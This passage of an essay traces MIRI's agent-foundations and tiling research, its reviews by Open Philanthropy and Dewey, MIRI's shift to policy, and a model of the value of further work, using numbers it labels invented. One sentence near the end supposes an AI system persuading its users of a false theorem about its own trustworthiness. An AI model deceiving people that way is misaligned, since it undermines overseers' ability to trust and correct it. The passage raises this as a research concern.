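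By September 2026 some heads of AI companies were also calling for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could make a slowdown easier to verify, but they don't slow development themselves. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry didn't need to slow down, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

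A delay also helps only if people use it to do useful research. MIRI had been campaigning for a halt since 2023, and in mid-2024 it announced that it was parting with its theorists. In the comments on MIRI's newsletter, one reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause wouldn't sponsor the research that the pause was for. Another argued for maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment. Someone from MIRI's side replied that its leaders had too little hope in this research to keep supporting it, but that they were personally glad it existed.

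### The verdicts of 2016 and 2017

Outsiders had doubted the research much earlier. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its most noteworthy recent results. Its reviewers included Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Amodei, Christopher Olah and eight academics. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. It compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally didn't think solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks. Ten years later, this judgement looks good, because neural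 networks do much of the work of building their successors.

The review has weaknesses as evidence about tiling, however. Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty. Only one, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with systems that reason about systems like themselves, and its outside reviewer found it technically impressive. Open Philanthropy also called its verdict on relevance particularly tentative. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. That may be true, but the prediction would have been convenient for MIRI in either case.

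Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. One reason for giving the grant was that the verdict might be wrong. Few other people worked on the problem, and traditional funders were less likely to support MIRI's work than most other research that Open Philanthropy could fund.

In 2017, Dewey published his own assessment of MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design". That work, which included tiling, aimed to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way.

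Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's reasoning, including that designers will make mistakes if they have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason, and that some of those mistakes could be catastrophic. But he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, had inspired some researchers but had not helped in any of these ways.

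He gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems, assuming that little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he expected other approaches to work, especially learning from people. He still wanted some of the work to continue, because other researchers and funders would probably neglect it. He also respected the judgement of MIRI's staff enough to put the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was above 1 per cent.

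Soares replied with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, this small decision was still a major source of security holes. Soares worried about early design choices of that kind. He didn't think the code of an advanced AI system had to be free of bugs or proven safe, and he expected most serious flaws to stop the system from working or make it obviously misaligned. Here he concedes a good deal to Christiano, who also thinks that dangerous, self-concealing faults are a small and special class.

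Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a better case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy later added $2,652,500 over two years. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still ranked MIRI's approach among the most controversial in AI safety.

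### From a research team to one researcher

By then MIRI had its own doubts. In 2017 it had turned to more engineering-heavy research directions, and in December 2020 Soares reported that this effort had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in MIRI's strategy update that MIRI had become less hopeful of a technical solution in time, while politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives the objective as persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

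One dissenter at MIRI argued, in a note in Bourgon's update, that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and wanted MIRI to use its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. But Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first, for instance through brain emulation, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

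Expectations about timing were an important part of this. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 because Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that such work would produce significant results soon enough. Money was not the obvious constraint, since in December MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

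The founders of the field had therefore lost hope that the theory would arrive in time. This doesn't mean they thought it unimportant, and it doesn't support Christiano's view that AI systems could handle the problem themselves.

Demski had worked full time on the team since 2017. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. When he advertised for collaborators that November, he knew of no one else from the earlier tiling work who was still pursuing it, and he thought this was partly because of short timelines. He also admitted that tiling results were a long way from producing practical advice that wasn't already obvious.

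In his funding request, Demski names slow progress as the biggest problem with the research and expects progress to remain slow. Work this abstract often takes decades to become useful in practice, whereas many people expect superintelligence within a few years. He thinks AI might soon be able to speed up the research a great deal, though this may still come too late.

He requested $144,000 for one year, including a salary at 60 per cent of what he could earn elsewhere. He expected $100,000 from a single private donor. His *project update* reports that he secured funding for 2025 and 2026. In spring 2025 he ran a project with four mentees, two of whom, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his coauthors on *Understanding Trust*. For 2026 he planned to work on concepts and abstraction, to mentor at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and to pursue some ideas for experiments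 on machine learning systems. He was also looking for funding for 2027.

A few others have contributed, including Payor with *Working through a small tiling result*. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to extend the theorem of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport to agents that can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs. The original theorem assumes that an agent values its future choice as highly as the best specific action. The extension allows the agent to undervalue that choice, as long as the amount shrinks to zero *on average* over time. If the proof is correct, this removes some of the implausible self-trust that the theorem requires. But the average can go to zero while large errors still occur on rare occasions, and a single large error is enough for an agent to rewrite itself.

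### The value of more work now

A rough estimate of what further research is worth needs three probabilities:

$$V = D \times U \times C.$$

D is the chance that things go well if somebody solves stable self-improvement and badly if nobody does. U is the chance that, in that case, nobody would solve it in time without the extra work. C is the chance that, if both are true, the extra work changes the outcome. Their product, V, is the chance that the extra work turns a bad outcome into a good one.

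All the numbers in the following table are invented. They imagine a small team that starts work now.

| Invented case | D: decisive | U: otherwise unsolved | C: work changes the outcome | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty years left | 20% | 30% | 2% | 0.12% |
| Three years left | 20% | 90% | 0.2% | 0.036% |
| Three years left, then a pause or AI help with the theory | 20% | 70% | 1% | 0.14% |

Shorter timelines raise U because other people have less time to solve the problem. They also lower C, because the team has less time to finish and developers have less time to use the result. Urgency alone therefore doesn't show that V is higher. Between the first two rows, U triples but C falls to a tenth, so V drops by 70 per cent.

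The third row is an argument from a reader's comment on MIRI's newsletter, that this kind of theory should be ready for when AI systems can help with it. A clear statement of an open problem could then be worth more than a half-finished proof. Demski has since tried what he calls "vibe research", by analogy with letting an AI system write one's code. The argument depends on the AI's help being trustworthy. Subtle errors in theorems are a nuisance, but it would be dangerous if an AI system persuaded its users of a false theorem about its own trustworthiness.

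The main figures in the dispute disagree about different factors. On Arbital, Christiano argues, in effect, that U is low because a human-level reasoner could do the work when needed. Yudkowsky and Soares have given up mainly because they think C is too low. Demski would put D higher than most people would, partly because he thinks tiling could also show when people can justifiably trust AI systems. Dewey's 10 per cent corresponds roughly to D × U for MIRI's whole agenda, since he assumed that the theory was already mature. If he was right, and if more work had a 1 per cent chance of getting a mature theory to developers in time, V would be 0.1 per cent.

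Even a low V can justify a few researchers, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the five-hundredth. Suppose that the value of research on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it. One more researcher then adds about

$$\frac{W}{n},$$

where W is the importance of the problem and n is the number of people already there. Let tiling have an importance of 1 and two researchers, and let a rival field such as interpretability have an importance of 50 and 500 researchers. These numbers are invented too. The next person adds about 1/2 to tiling and 50/500, or 1/10, to the rival field. Tiling is the better choice for that person, although the rival field matters fifty times as much.

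Tiling keeps this advantage only until it has about 10 of the 502 researchers, with the other 492 in the rival field. After that, another researcher would do more good in the rival field. If tiling's importance were only 0.1, the best number would be about one, so even the present two would be slightly too many.

This calculation probably overstates the case for working on tiling. Two people can make progress on the problem only if a small effort is enough, and Demski's slow progress suggests that it may not be. The field is also small partly because Yudkowsky and Soares, who knew it as well as anyone, decided that it was unlikely to produce useful results in time. Their departure is therefore evidence about C as well as an opportunity for newcomers. The calculation also treats all work on tiling as equally useful, although Demski's model of two different reasoners fits present needs better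 than another theorem about an agent and its exact copy would.
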